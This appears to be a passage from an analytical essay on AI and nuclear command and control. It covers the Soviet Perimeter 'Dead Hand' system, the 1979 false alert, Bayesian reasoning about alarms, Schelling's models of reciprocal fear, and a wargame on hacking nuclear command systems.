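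American planners could also have gone wrong by assuming that Soviet forces meant to launch on warning because American forces had that option. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so its radar warning left too little time for a comfortable decision, and satellites did not add much. Soviet planners in the late 1960s considered launching on warning but chose to ride out an attack before retaliating, which did not require many launchers to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

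Propaganda is easier to recognise when it comes from a politician than from a sales department. Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, obviously wanted an effect when he invoked the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025. Companies that sell military software also have a motive to exaggerate, though a milder one. Much of the open evidence on military AI comes from these companies or from the trade press.

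Saalman admits that the exact role of AI in these systems is not always public, and she hedges many of her entries. Two Chinese bombers, for instance, "may have some level of AI inclusion". Her category of nuclear-related systems is also very wide and includes an AI-piloted American test aircraft and a Shanghai skills competition for AI in civil nuclear energy. The survey is useful if people read it as a list of leads to investigate, but a hurried reader may mistake possible uses of AI for confirmed ones.

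Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) examines the classic case of secrecy taken as guilt. In 2003, American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Analysts who found little evidence of the weapons took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. Under that assumption, almost no search result could have changed their minds.

A rival's silence about its launch software should count for little as evidence that it has automated its launch decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state which had automated them would keep the software secret 95 per cent of the time, and a state which had not would do so 90 per cent of the time, since both have other reasons for secrecy. An analyst who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and then learned that the software was secret, should raise the probability of automation from 50 to about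 51 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51), a good deal less than most people would raise it.

Saalman reports that Indian envoys she interviewed in 2018 refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, and that references to nuclear lessons in online coverage of Indian AI summits have since disappeared. This could be concealment, but it could also be ordinary diplomatic caution and poor website maintenance.

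The last source of error is that two governments may mean different things by the same words. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 American nuclear policy goes further and keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. If software alone judged that an attack was under way and a person then decided whether to fire, the arrangement would be consistent with the joint statement but arguably violate the American policy.

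China's wording on human control has become less specific since 2024. A 2021 Chinese paper called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" without naming which ones. The 2024 statement by the US and Chinese presidents named nuclear weapons. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to the vaguer phrase, and its official English version introduced a new term, "human primacy". Saalman takes this as a sign that Chinese policy remains unclear and may be changing. It may also be a drafting habit, since a general paper on arms control has less reason to single out nuclear weapons than the presidents' statement did.

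The Pentagon speaks of "human control" of nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons it asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment", because "control" would imply that somebody supervises a missile all the way to its target. A foreign reader who didn't know the reason might think that Washington had weakened one promise, or that it had two standards for an aircraft able to carry both kinds of weapon.

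Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has asked the US and Chinese governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. He fears that each government could use the same words to justify a different degree of machine autonomy.

### Perimeter

People have made both possible mistakes about Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system that became famous in the West as the "Dead Hand". For years Western governments knew too little about it, and since then many people have believed too much about it.

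If a state waits for the first detonations before launching its missiles, those detonations may kill the people who are supposed to give the order. Soviet designers dealt with this by splitting the order in two. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leaders would confer and could send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which switched on the channels that carry a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders decided whether to fire. One Soviet official told Podvig that the leaders might have let a single missile or even a single explosion go unanswered, assuming it was an accident.

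Perimeter was one of the backups. The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if its crew established that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff were gone. The crew could then launch special command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit the launch order by radio to the missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

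IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which follows a 2009 article in Wired, describes the machine's role further. The system first looked for signs of a nuclear explosion, then checked whether its lines to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack appeared for some time (probably between 15 minutes and an hour), the system shut itself down on the assumption that somebody was alive to give orders. If the lines were dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

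In both accounts, the machine checked the conditions and a person decided, but Podvig says it is unknown how much autonomy the crew had. They would have been underground, cut off from everyone, with instruments indicating that their government was dead. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that Blair was uneasy when he learned of the system, because it put launch orders in the hands of a few people and relied so heavily on automation.

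Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss a fully automatic Dead Hand, in which the reserve post would issue the launch order by itself once the conditions were met. The leadership would have switched this mode on during a period of danger and told the Americans. The proposal did not get enough support, and according to Podvig the system never operated in that mode. When Rendall and colleagues call the Dead Hand a precedent for automating launch decisions, they credit the Soviet Union with more automation than it seems to have accepted. The Dead Hand is better evidence that a frightened government seriously considered full automation and rejected it.

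Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, who both knew the system, told Wired that its purpose was to restrain their own side, according to a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. They said that guaranteed retaliation would keep an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early in a crisis. This makes sense, because a leader who knows that his forces will retaliate even if he dies has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. But people who have worked on such an alarming system have a motive to present it as a safeguard.

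David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) dates the first test of Perimeter to 1984. The Western public learned of the system in October 1993, when Blair described it in the New York Times after talking to Russian specialists. Yarynich published his own account ten years later. It is not publicly known how much American intelligence had found out before Blair's article. Wired reported in 2009 that former senior White House and State Department officials said they had never heard of the system.

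From the 1960s until 1991, the United States had rockets that could broadcast launch orders for missile and bomber crews to carry out. Even an alert American analyst who tracked the test flight of a Soviet command rocket could easily have assumed that it copied the American system, and not guessed that its signal went straight to the silos.

Underestimating Perimeter could have been disastrous. A planner who thought that killing the leaders in Moscow would stop the Soviet missiles might have considered a first strike, and a system he had never heard of could not deter him. Overestimating Perimeter leads to different mistakes. If Americans believe that Russian computers will launch missiles by themselves, they will see less reason to call Moscow to explain a stray missile and more reason to attack the computers. They may also want a similar system of their own, as Lowther and McGiffin did.

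Another, less dramatic underestimate concerns warning rather than launch. A navy might send submarines close to a rival's coast, believing that the rival's experienced officers will take their time to interpret the move. If those officers now rely on software trained to flag such movements as preparations for attack, the move is more dangerous than the navy thinks.

The present state of Perimeter is uncertain. In December 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that the system existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved. The National Security Archive was more cautious, writing in 2012 that the system might have operated as late as the early 1990s and that only Russian declassification could answer the remaining questions. Podvig thinks that Russian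 command procedures have probably kept their Soviet basis but may differ in some respects.

The two officers were in a position to know, and their statements agree, so some version of Perimeter probably remains in service. But their state benefits if its enemies believe the system is active. No public source shows which of the system's steps a computer performs today or whether any involve AI.

### Brezhnev's complaint

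Soviet leaders had to judge American machines on even less evidence in November 1979, after test data put a false Soviet attack on NORAD's screens. They had American newspaper reports, but the National Security Archive says it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed any sign of the alert. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev to President Jimmy Carter on 13 November, according to the covering memo by Carter's secretary of state (Vance 1979), or on 14 November, according to the National Security Archive's summary.

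Brezhnev was prepared to accept that the alarm was an error, but he still called it "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. He thought it was worse because reportedly nobody had told the president, the defense secretary or any other responsible official, so the world could apparently come to the edge of disaster without American leaders knowing. He also refused to blame only the computer, because people had made the decisions that followed.

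Jervis had argued that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and better planned than it is. Brezhnev's message doesn't fit that pattern well. He feared that the American system was less centralised than he had supposed, and that officers and machines might start a conflict on their own. He did not suggest that Carter had staged the alert as a provocation.

He was right about some of the facts. Senator Gary Hart later asked officers at NORAD why nobody had informed the president or the defense secretary. They answered that almost from the outset they had seen a very high probability that the warning was false. This is a reasonable answer, but Moscow had no means of knowing it. (Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, wrote that the alarm did reach Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in a telephone call at three in the morning. Historians have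 since questioned that story, partly because the alarm came in the middle of the morning, Washington time.)

Carter administration officials argued about the tone of the reply and Moscow's motives. The Pentagon and Brzezinski's staff took charge of the reply. NATO would decide in a few weeks on new American missiles in Europe, and the State Department expected Moscow to use the incident to make the allies doubt American control of nuclear weapons.

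Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. In a memo of 16 November (State Department, 1979), he wrote that it was not very sensible to look for hidden political purposes, and asked whether Americans would not also worry if they learned of a similar false alert on the Soviet side. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He considered the draft reply gratuitously insulting.

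Vance approved the harsher version by accident and then chose not to reopen the matter. On 4 December a fairly junior official gave the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered that they had not meant to start a polemic and that their concern was natural.

Shulman's reading of the Soviet motive seems better. Brezhnev used a confidential channel, which was poorly suited to frightening European voters, and Soviet diplomats raised the subject again after the alarms of June 1980, six months after NATO made its decision. The suspicion was not absurd, though, because Brezhnev could have been both sincerely worried and glad of the embarrassment.

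In their reply, American officials made a mistake that Jervis described. People who know they mean no harm tend to assume that others know it too. The officials had seen American officers check the sensors and call off the alert, so a complaint about loss of control sounded to them like propaganda. They told Moscow that their system was reliable but gave it little to help it judge that claim.

By June 1980 the United States had spent three decades studying Soviet nuclear forces. That month, reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American false alert might set off a chain reaction if Soviet duty officers detected American forces getting ready. An unnamed official would not rule it out. "I hope they have as secure a system as we do," he said.

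### What they say about each other now

Chinese experts study American military AI closely. Saalman finds American systems prominent in papers from Chinese military institutes, defence companies and universities, including a review of the year's military AI that Wang Yashen and colleagues published in April 2025. Much of this work draws on Western writing. These experts discuss American advances in drone swarms, in human-machine teams, and in running AI models on small devices in the field. They also repeat Western statements on the importance of human control.

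This can make the evidence circular. A Chinese engineer may describe a capability because an American think tank speculated about it, and an American analyst may then read the engineer's paper as evidence of a Chinese programme. Saalman thinks American work also influences what Chinese scientists develop, so the analyst will sometimes be right.

Chinese analysts worry more that American computers will find Chinese missiles than that an American computer will start a war. In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that AI could put leaders under pressure to strike early just by weakening the credibility of China's ability to retaliate, without destroying it. They also wrote that better reconnaissance could help by giving leaders more credible information where governments distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. In 2025 Lu Chuanying, a former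 head of a Chinese research centre on internet governance, argued that AI in nuclear command systems would be opaque and that people would doubt its decisions in an emergency.

In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Those strikes were conventional, and choosing targets in Iran is very different from nuclear command. But a military's conduct in war is much better evidence than a policy paper of what it will delegate to software, and Chinese analysts would be careless to ignore it.

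American analysts mostly complain that they have too little information. They rely largely on secondary sources for what they know of Chinese nuclear command, and the better accounts are tentative. A 2024 report for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute says that in a nuclear campaign orders would "most likely" go directly from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, to the launch units. Saalman ranks China a distant second to the United States in how much it officially publishes about AI and nuclear weapons, but she also criticizes Washington. The Trump administration issued no nuclear posture review in 2025, so it is unclear whether the 2022 promise to keep a human "in the loop" is still policy, although nobody has withdrawn it and General Cotton repeated it in March 2025.

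An article from the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institution, shows how evidence about a rival can be misreported. It cites SIPRI's February 2026 study for the claim that China is integrating AI into warship management systems and using large language models to evaluate threat patterns, and it concludes that Beijing is building capabilities while declining to define the limits. But Saalman's summary lists both under India. Her entries for China instead include missile guidance, early-warning platforms and uncrewed aircraft and vessels.

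Two of the article's three examples of Chinese AI appear to be Indian. This looks like a slip in copying from a survey of three countries, though the mistake matches what an American defence writer would have expected. The complaint about undefined limits may well be fair without those two examples, but another analyst who cites the article will repeat the mistake and attribute it to SIPRI.

The same article treats Russia mainly as a problem of time, because its hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons shorten the time between detecting a launch and having to respond. Russian fears of American AI seem close to the Chinese ones. McDonnell and colleagues described the General Staff's concern for its retaliatory forces in 2023, and Chen and Zhu had already written that Moscow, like Beijing, feared for its mobile launchers. Both accounts describe Russian fears from outside and predate the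 newest AI systems. Podvig, who writes from knowledge of Russian sources, says little about AI. In 2025 he showed how badly Washington misread Soviet forces and how little Moscow did to explain them.

The analysts also have similar worries about their own forces. Chen and Zhu feared that American AI would find missiles on mobile launchers. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, raised the concern that AI and advanced sensors would make American submarines easier to find. It suggested putting some American missiles on mobile launchers.

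## How distrust on both sides raises nuclear risk

A government's doubts about its rival's machines affect how it interprets warnings from its own. If Russian leaders think American software might launch missiles by mistake, they have more reason to believe a Russian radar that reports incoming missiles, though any doubts about the radar itself are a reason to disbelieve it. Probability theory can be used to work out how much each doubt matters once an alarm has sounded. The doubts also influence what governments do before an alarm, which can cause the doubts to reinforce each other.

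### How far to believe an alarm

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the chance that an attack is under way once the warning system has raised an alarm:

P(attack given alarm) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the chance of an attack before taking the alarm into account, h is the detection rate (how often the system raises an alarm if there is an attack), and f is the false-alarm rate (how often it raises one if there is no attack). The top of the fraction is the chance of a true alarm, and the bottom is the chance of any alarm.

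The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, on a single night during a crisis, a system would detect 99 per cent of attacks, so h is 0.99, and that p and f are both 0.001. The chance of a true alarm that night is 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099, and the chance of a false one is 0.999 × 0.001, or 0.000999. These are nearly equal, so an alarm is about 50 per cent likely to be real.

Now suppose the leaders fear that the rival's machines may fire in error. They still put the chance of a deliberate attack at 0.001, but they add 0.002 for a mistaken one, which raises p to 0.003. Their sensors have not changed, yet the same alarm is now about 75 per cent likely to be real. If they also decide that their own system gives ten times as many false alarms as they had thought, the chance that the alarm is real drops to about 23 per cent.

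| | False-alarm rate 0.001 | False-alarm rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack 0.001 | about 50% | about 9% |
| Chance of attack 0.003 | about 75% | about 23% |

A government is therefore more likely to believe its own alarm if it distrusts its rival's machines, and less likely if it distrusts its own. In this example, a government with both doubts believes the alarm less than a government with neither. If distrust had no other effects, a little distrust of one's own equipment would be a useful safeguard.

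The answer depends heavily on p. One in a thousand per night is far too high for peacetime, because it would mean an attack about every three years. If p were one in a million, an alarm from the better system would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. Roughly these odds favoured the officers who disbelieved their screens in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

Fear of the rival's machines also weakens the argument that Stanislav Petrov used in 1983, that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. That is a good reason to doubt a deliberate attack. But a malfunction might well launch five missiles, so an officer who takes malfunctions seriously cannot dismiss a small attack as implausible. (There is something to set against this. A few missiles fired by mistake would not destroy a large arsenal, so they give its owner much less reason to fire back at once.)

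Leaders need more than the probability of an attack to decide whether to launch. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980), an economist who shaped much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, gives a rule for deciding whether to strike a rival who may be about to strike. Under this rule, leaders should strike only if the odds of an attack exceed the ratio of the harm from striking by mistake to the harm from failing to strike when the rival really is about to attack. The same rule works for launching on an alarm. If leaders think a mistaken launch is twice as bad as a launch that comes too late, they should launch only if the odds of a real attack are better than two to one, a probability of about 67 per cent.

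Of the four alarms in the table, only the 75 per cent one passes that test. These leaders would act on it only because they fear the rival's machines. Most people would surely put the ratio much higher than two, since a mistaken launch starts a war where there was none. A higher ratio raises the threshold but does not remove it.

### The fear of missing an attack

Leaders who doubt their own warning system may worry that it will miss a real attack as well as raise false alarms. Those who worry about a missed attack will not be very reassured when the system reports no attack.

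The leaders in the earlier example think an alarm from their satellites is 75 per cent likely to be real. They wait for their radars as an independent check, and the radars detect nothing. If the radars would detect 99 per cent of attacks, this result lowers the chance of an attack from 75 to about 3 per cent. But if the leaders suspect that hackers have got into the radar network, so that it would now detect only half of all attacks, the chance falls only to about 60 per cent. Distrust of the rival made the alarm believable, and because the leaders also distrust their own radars, the check can do little to correct it.

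A government that fears it will miss an attack, or that its orders will not get through after one, can put its forces on higher alert by sending submarines to sea, moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons and keeping bomber crews near their aircraft. It can also use pre-delegation, giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, so that killing the leaders or cutting their communications does not prevent retaliation. Or it can give more of the work to machines, which are faster than people and can act without contact with the capital. All three measures make a failure to retaliate less likely, but pre-delegation and automation do so by removing people who might have stopped a mistaken launch.

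Warning officers face the same trade-off in a less visible form. Schelling describes a system that can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an aircraft. A government can reduce both errors by spending more, but with the equipment it has, it can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If officers demand less evidence before they call something an attack, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. As an attack becomes more likely, even a calm and sensible government lets them demand less evidence, and so accepts a higher risk of starting a war by mistake.

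A high alert can also be hard to end. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) describes a hypothetical case in which two countries have both gone on extraordinary alert after an accident. Both want to stand down, but the first to do so is exposed until the other follows. Meanwhile, accidents are more likely than usual, and each side is more likely to misinterpret them.

He did not think every alert measure was dangerous. Keeping some bombers in the air at all times might well cause more crashes, but those bombers would survive a surprise attack on their bases, so the government would be under less pressure to act on a doubtful warning. Submarines at sea have the same advantage. The most worrying alert measures are those that only make it easier to fire quickly.

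### How the rival reads these steps

Schelling's best-known illustration of the problem is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for the research institute RAND, examines whether such fears can multiply between two rational opponents until a small initial risk becomes a large one.

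In the simplest version of his model, they do not. He gives peace a value of 1 to each side and a war that both start at once a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or a mistake, and both sides know that chance. If it is 20 per cent for each, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. These values already include the risk of a mistaken or irrational attack, so neither side gains anything by also considering the other's fears.

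In this model, fear adds no danger until one side's chance of a mistaken attack passes 50 per cent, and then war is certain. At 80 per cent, the other side can expect −0.14 from waiting and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks. The first side can work this out, so it attacks too.

Real governments rarely know each other's risks this precisely, and they do not decide like a single calculating player. Schelling shows that fear again builds up gradually once the model allows for this. If the burglar and the householder shoot out of nervousness, each man's nervousness adds to the other's. A cabinet can behave similarly even if every member is rational. Its members may need different amounts of evidence before they favour an attack, and the decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. As the danger grows, so does the chance that enough of them will favour attacking. Some advisers have failed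 to join the American emergency conference in time, so an American decision could also depend partly on who happens to be present.

The spiral also returns when warning systems are imperfect, and this version is the closest to the problem of automated warning. Each side adjusts how much evidence it requires before attacking according to how likely the other is to attack. If one side accepts more false alarms, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to accept more false alarms too.

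How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that whenever one state's risk of a mistaken launch rises, the other reacts in a way that raises its own risk by half as much. A fault adds 1 percentage point to the first state's risk, so the second's rises by half a point, the first's by another quarter, and so on. The increases shrink each time, and the first state's risk ends up about 1.3 points higher and the second's about 0.7. If each state matches nine-tenths of the other's increase, their risks end up about 5.3 and 4.7 points higher. If each matches all of it, both risks keep rising.

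The same process can begin with a government that has no hostile intention. Suppose it worries that a cyberattack could cut off its launch orders, so it gives some commanders authority to retaliate on their own. Its rival learns that more people can now start a nuclear war, and that they would have less information than the president when deciding. The rival raises its estimate of p, perhaps from 0.001 to 0.003 as in the first example, and finds its own alarms more believable. It then puts its missiles on higher alert. The first government knows it only meant to protect its ability to retaliate, so it takes the alert as a sign of hostility.

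Schelling points out that a government's rules for how much evidence of an attack it needs depend on how long it would wait to be sure. Satellites cannot detect an instruction to accept weaker evidence, so two governments that would both prefer to be more cautious would find it hard to hold each other to an agreement. They may end up with more risk than either wants, a situation that game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

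The spiral is not inevitable, even in Schelling's model. If the rival's warning system becomes more reliable, the rival's forces are more likely to escape a surprise attack and retaliate. A mistaken attack would then do more harm to the attacker, which is a reason to demand better evidence before launching. The model shows how a spiral could happen without anybody being foolish or aggressive, but Schelling does not claim to know how strongly real governments react to each other.

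### A wargame with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested what people do when they cannot rely on their own nuclear command. They ran the same wargame with 115 teams in the United States, Norway, Thailand, Argentina and online. Of the 580 players, 71 per cent were American, 56 per cent were senior professionals and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

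Teams of four to six people played the cabinet of Our State, a fictional country in a dispute over territory with Other State, an equally strong neighbour. Both had nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers. In the first scenario, Other State took over the disputed region and threatened to use any means to keep it. In the second, it invaded Our State and prepared its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The teams had no live opponent. They wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 actions, and then answered survey questions individually. The game took about three hours.

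The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group learned of a "vulnerability", meaning that Other State could probably hack Our State's NC3 and cut off its ability to launch. A second group had only an "exploit", a way to do the same to Other State. A third had both, and a control group had neither. The descriptions of the vulnerability and the exploit were almost identical. Both described an attack with a high chance of success whose effect would last for an unknown time.

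| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 0% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | 11% |

The teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second scenario, while almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit did. If people who doubt their own command tend to strike early, the teams with only a vulnerability should have been the most aggressive. About 60 per cent of their players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some explained that they did not think their weapons would work.

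The exploit had the more dangerous effect. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans for counterforce attacks, meaning attacks on Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on its NC3. More than 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans, although nothing in their briefing said they had one. Schneider and colleagues conclude that misplaced confidence was more dangerous than fear.

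Fear did contribute in some of the teams that had both. One team wrote in its plan, "We must assume our NC3 system is compromised", and then attacked Other State's NC3 first to buy time. This resembles Schelling's example of the burglar and the homeowner, in which each may shoot for fear that the other will shoot first, except that the team aimed to disrupt its rival's command and control rather than to deal a fatal blow.

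The vulnerability also led some teams towards pre-delegation and automation. One team in the first scenario authorised lower commanders to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the NC3 system, and planned to tell Other State so. Another wanted to publicise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces, and a third planned to move its NC3 to an autonomous level. These teams hoped that a threat of automatic retaliation would make the rival less confident in its cyberattack. Under the first team's plan, though, a commander who lost contact with headquarters would have had to decide whether the cause was a cyberattack or a fault such as a broken cable, and a mistake could have started a nuclear war.

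Schneider and colleagues write that many teams made choices of this kind, and they support the claim with quotations from the plans rather than a rate for each group. The evidence shows that people in this position, including those with submarines, consider such choices, but it doesn't show how often a real government would make them.

The figures for nuclear use also rest on few cases. If the four groups were about the same size, 21 per cent means roughly six teams. None of the vulnerable teams used nuclear weapons, but neither did the control group, so the game cannot show that a vulnerability reduced nuclear use. The best evidence of restraint is what the players said in the surveys. The alert figures add little, because the vulnerable teams matched the control group in the first scenario and 81 per cent of all teams went on alert in the second.

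The experiment also leaves out two parts of the problem. The teams had no live opponent, so none could react to another's alert and the spiral could not develop. The vulnerability also affected the sending of orders, not the detection of attacks, so nobody had to decide in seven minutes whether a warning was real. The researchers also made the cyberattack much more effective than a real one would probably be, so that they could rule out weakness as the reason if players ignored it.

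### Forces that can wait

A state with a secure second-strike capability has little reason to act on a doubtful alarm. Schelling made this point in 1960, adding that its rival also benefits from knowing that the state can safely wait. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country experiment on trust in algorithms and later worked at the Pentagon, applies the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He thinks that the more confident states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

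In the earlier rule, submarines reduce the harm from waiting. If they cut it to a fifth, the ratio of the two harms rises from two to ten, and leaders should not launch unless an attack is at least 91 per cent likely. They would then not launch on the 75 per cent alarm, or on most of the other alarms that distrust might make believable.

This is a good argument, and probably the main reason mutual distrust has not been more dangerous. But it is strongest for states that are already secure. Horowitz expects countries that feel very vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate. If one of them does, its better-protected rival also has more to fear from a mistaken launch.

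The United States is a partial counterexample. Its missile submarines have given it a secure force, and therefore the option to wait, since 1960. Its war plans still came to include launch on warning because of its silo missiles.

Surviving missiles are also of little use if nobody can order their launch. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that reason, and some of the wargame players chose similar solutions.

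Leaders may also lose confidence in the nuclear forces themselves. Horowitz describes how drones might follow mobile launchers and sensors on the sea floor between Greenland, Iceland and Britain might detect passing submarines. He is not convinced that this would work, because a launcher would probably have moved by the time a missile arrived, and small underwater vehicles have limited power and trouble communicating. Still, as Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued in 2018, weaker confidence alone might put leaders under pressure.

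Fast conventional wars might also make launch on warning and pre-delegation more attractive, even to a state whose submarines are safe. Horowitz notes that if AI speeds up the fighting, leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons.

### Leaders who do not defer to machines

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks the worry about automated nuclear decisions is misplaced. Peter Singer, who writes about military technology, argues that political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power with anyone or anything. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to suppliers, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. (A secret nuclear programme might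 not advertise for suppliers, so this last point is weaker than the number suggests.)

He is probably right about leaders. The Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic system but did not adopt it. Horowitz gives a related reason, that leaders want to keep control over escalation and avoid limiting their own options.

But the spiral does not require any leader to obey a machine. In the Bayes calculation, a leader can weigh the alarm correctly and still get 75 per cent, because the calculation includes the leader's fear of the rival. A leader may also distrust the machine but have no other information to act on. Pre-delegation does not require deference to software either, because it gives the authority to other people.

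The objection is also about leaders' actual behavior, but p depends on what their rival believes about that behavior. An American president might be unwilling to follow a computer's advice but have no way to convince a Chinese general of this. A general who has read about the American push for AI could reasonably allow for some chance that the president would follow it.

Singer thinks AI makes a nuclear war started by humans more likely because it encourages an arms race that leaves both sides feeling less secure, makes a rival's strength harder to estimate, and helps weapons manoeuvre around sensors, which could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. He adds that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas that come up. He therefore disagrees less with people who worry about automation than his title suggests.

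### Better sensors

AI may also make warning systems more accurate. Horowitz, like Hays and Messmer, thinks faster software could give leaders more time to discover that a warning is false. In the earlier example, waiting for a trusted radar lowered the estimated chance of an attack from 75 to about 3 per cent.

Reducing false alarms is good in itself, but it also makes leaders more likely to act on those that remain. Suppose again that p is 0.003 and that leaders will launch if an attack is at least 67 per cent likely. If the system gives one false alarm in a hundred nights, an alarm is only 23 per cent likely to be real, so leaders ignore it. If an improved system gives one in a thousand nights, an alarm is 75 per cent likely to be real, so they launch, and any false alarm could start a war.

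Further improvement does help. At one false alarm in ten thousand nights, the leaders would still act on every alarm, but they would have far fewer false ones to act on. The most dangerous system in this example is good enough for leaders to believe and not yet good enough to deserve it. (The old system was safe only because it was useless for launching on warning, which would not have pleased a government that relied on it to protect its silo missiles.)

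Schelling had already argued that some improvements to warning systems could leave both sides worse off. If a new system catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, each government may adopt it for its own protection without considering the added danger to the other. Both then become more likely to attack by mistake.

The risk also depends on whether commanders know how reliable their warning system is. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, when automation bias is a particular danger. After some failures they may trust it too little, and with experience their trust should come to match its performance. With the numbers used here, commanders who believe the false-alarm rate is one in a thousand when it is really one in a hundred would treat a 9 per cent chance of attack as 50 per cent. If they also feared the rival's machines, they would treat a 23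 per cent chance as 75 per cent and launch.

Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the argument about AI and strategic stability, but he suggests that trusting a good missile-warning algorithm slightly too little might be safer than trusting it the correct amount, because it would protect against automation bias. That seems right for false alarms, as long as officers who doubt the algorithm's warnings do not also begin to worry about real attacks it might miss.

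## Why a state may want its rival to fear its machines

A government that fears an accidental war has good reason to show its rival that people control its weapons. But it may also gain if the rival fears its machines. Many nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying one out would probably bring disaster on the country that made it. The rival might take a threat more seriously if a machine would carry it out whether or not the leaders still wanted to.

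### Giving up the choice

In his 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguishes threats that everyone believes from threats that a state has to make believable. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted that Washington would fire missiles at Russia to defend France, since Russia could fire back. Promising to do so did little to reassure them, because a bluffing government would make the same promise.

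One solution is to remove the choice. An army with a bridge behind it can retreat, and an enemy who knows this may keep advancing. If the army burns the bridge it has to fight, so the enemy must decide whether it really wants a battle. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which puts the blame for an accident on whoever could still have prevented it when the other party no longer could. When both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that leaves this last chance to the other. (He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, though not the book itself.)

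A government could use automated launch to make a nuclear threat more credible. It would announce that a certain act will trigger a launch, connect its sensors to its missiles and remove the human decision between them. Its rival could no longer hope that the leaders would lose their nerve at the last moment. Schelling retells a Joseph Conrad story about a bomb-maker who walks around London with explosives in his pocket and his hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone because they believe he would use it. He would still have to choose to press the detonator, so his safety depends on what they think of his character. A government whose rival doubts it would choose to launch could try to get the same protection by leaving the launch to a machine.

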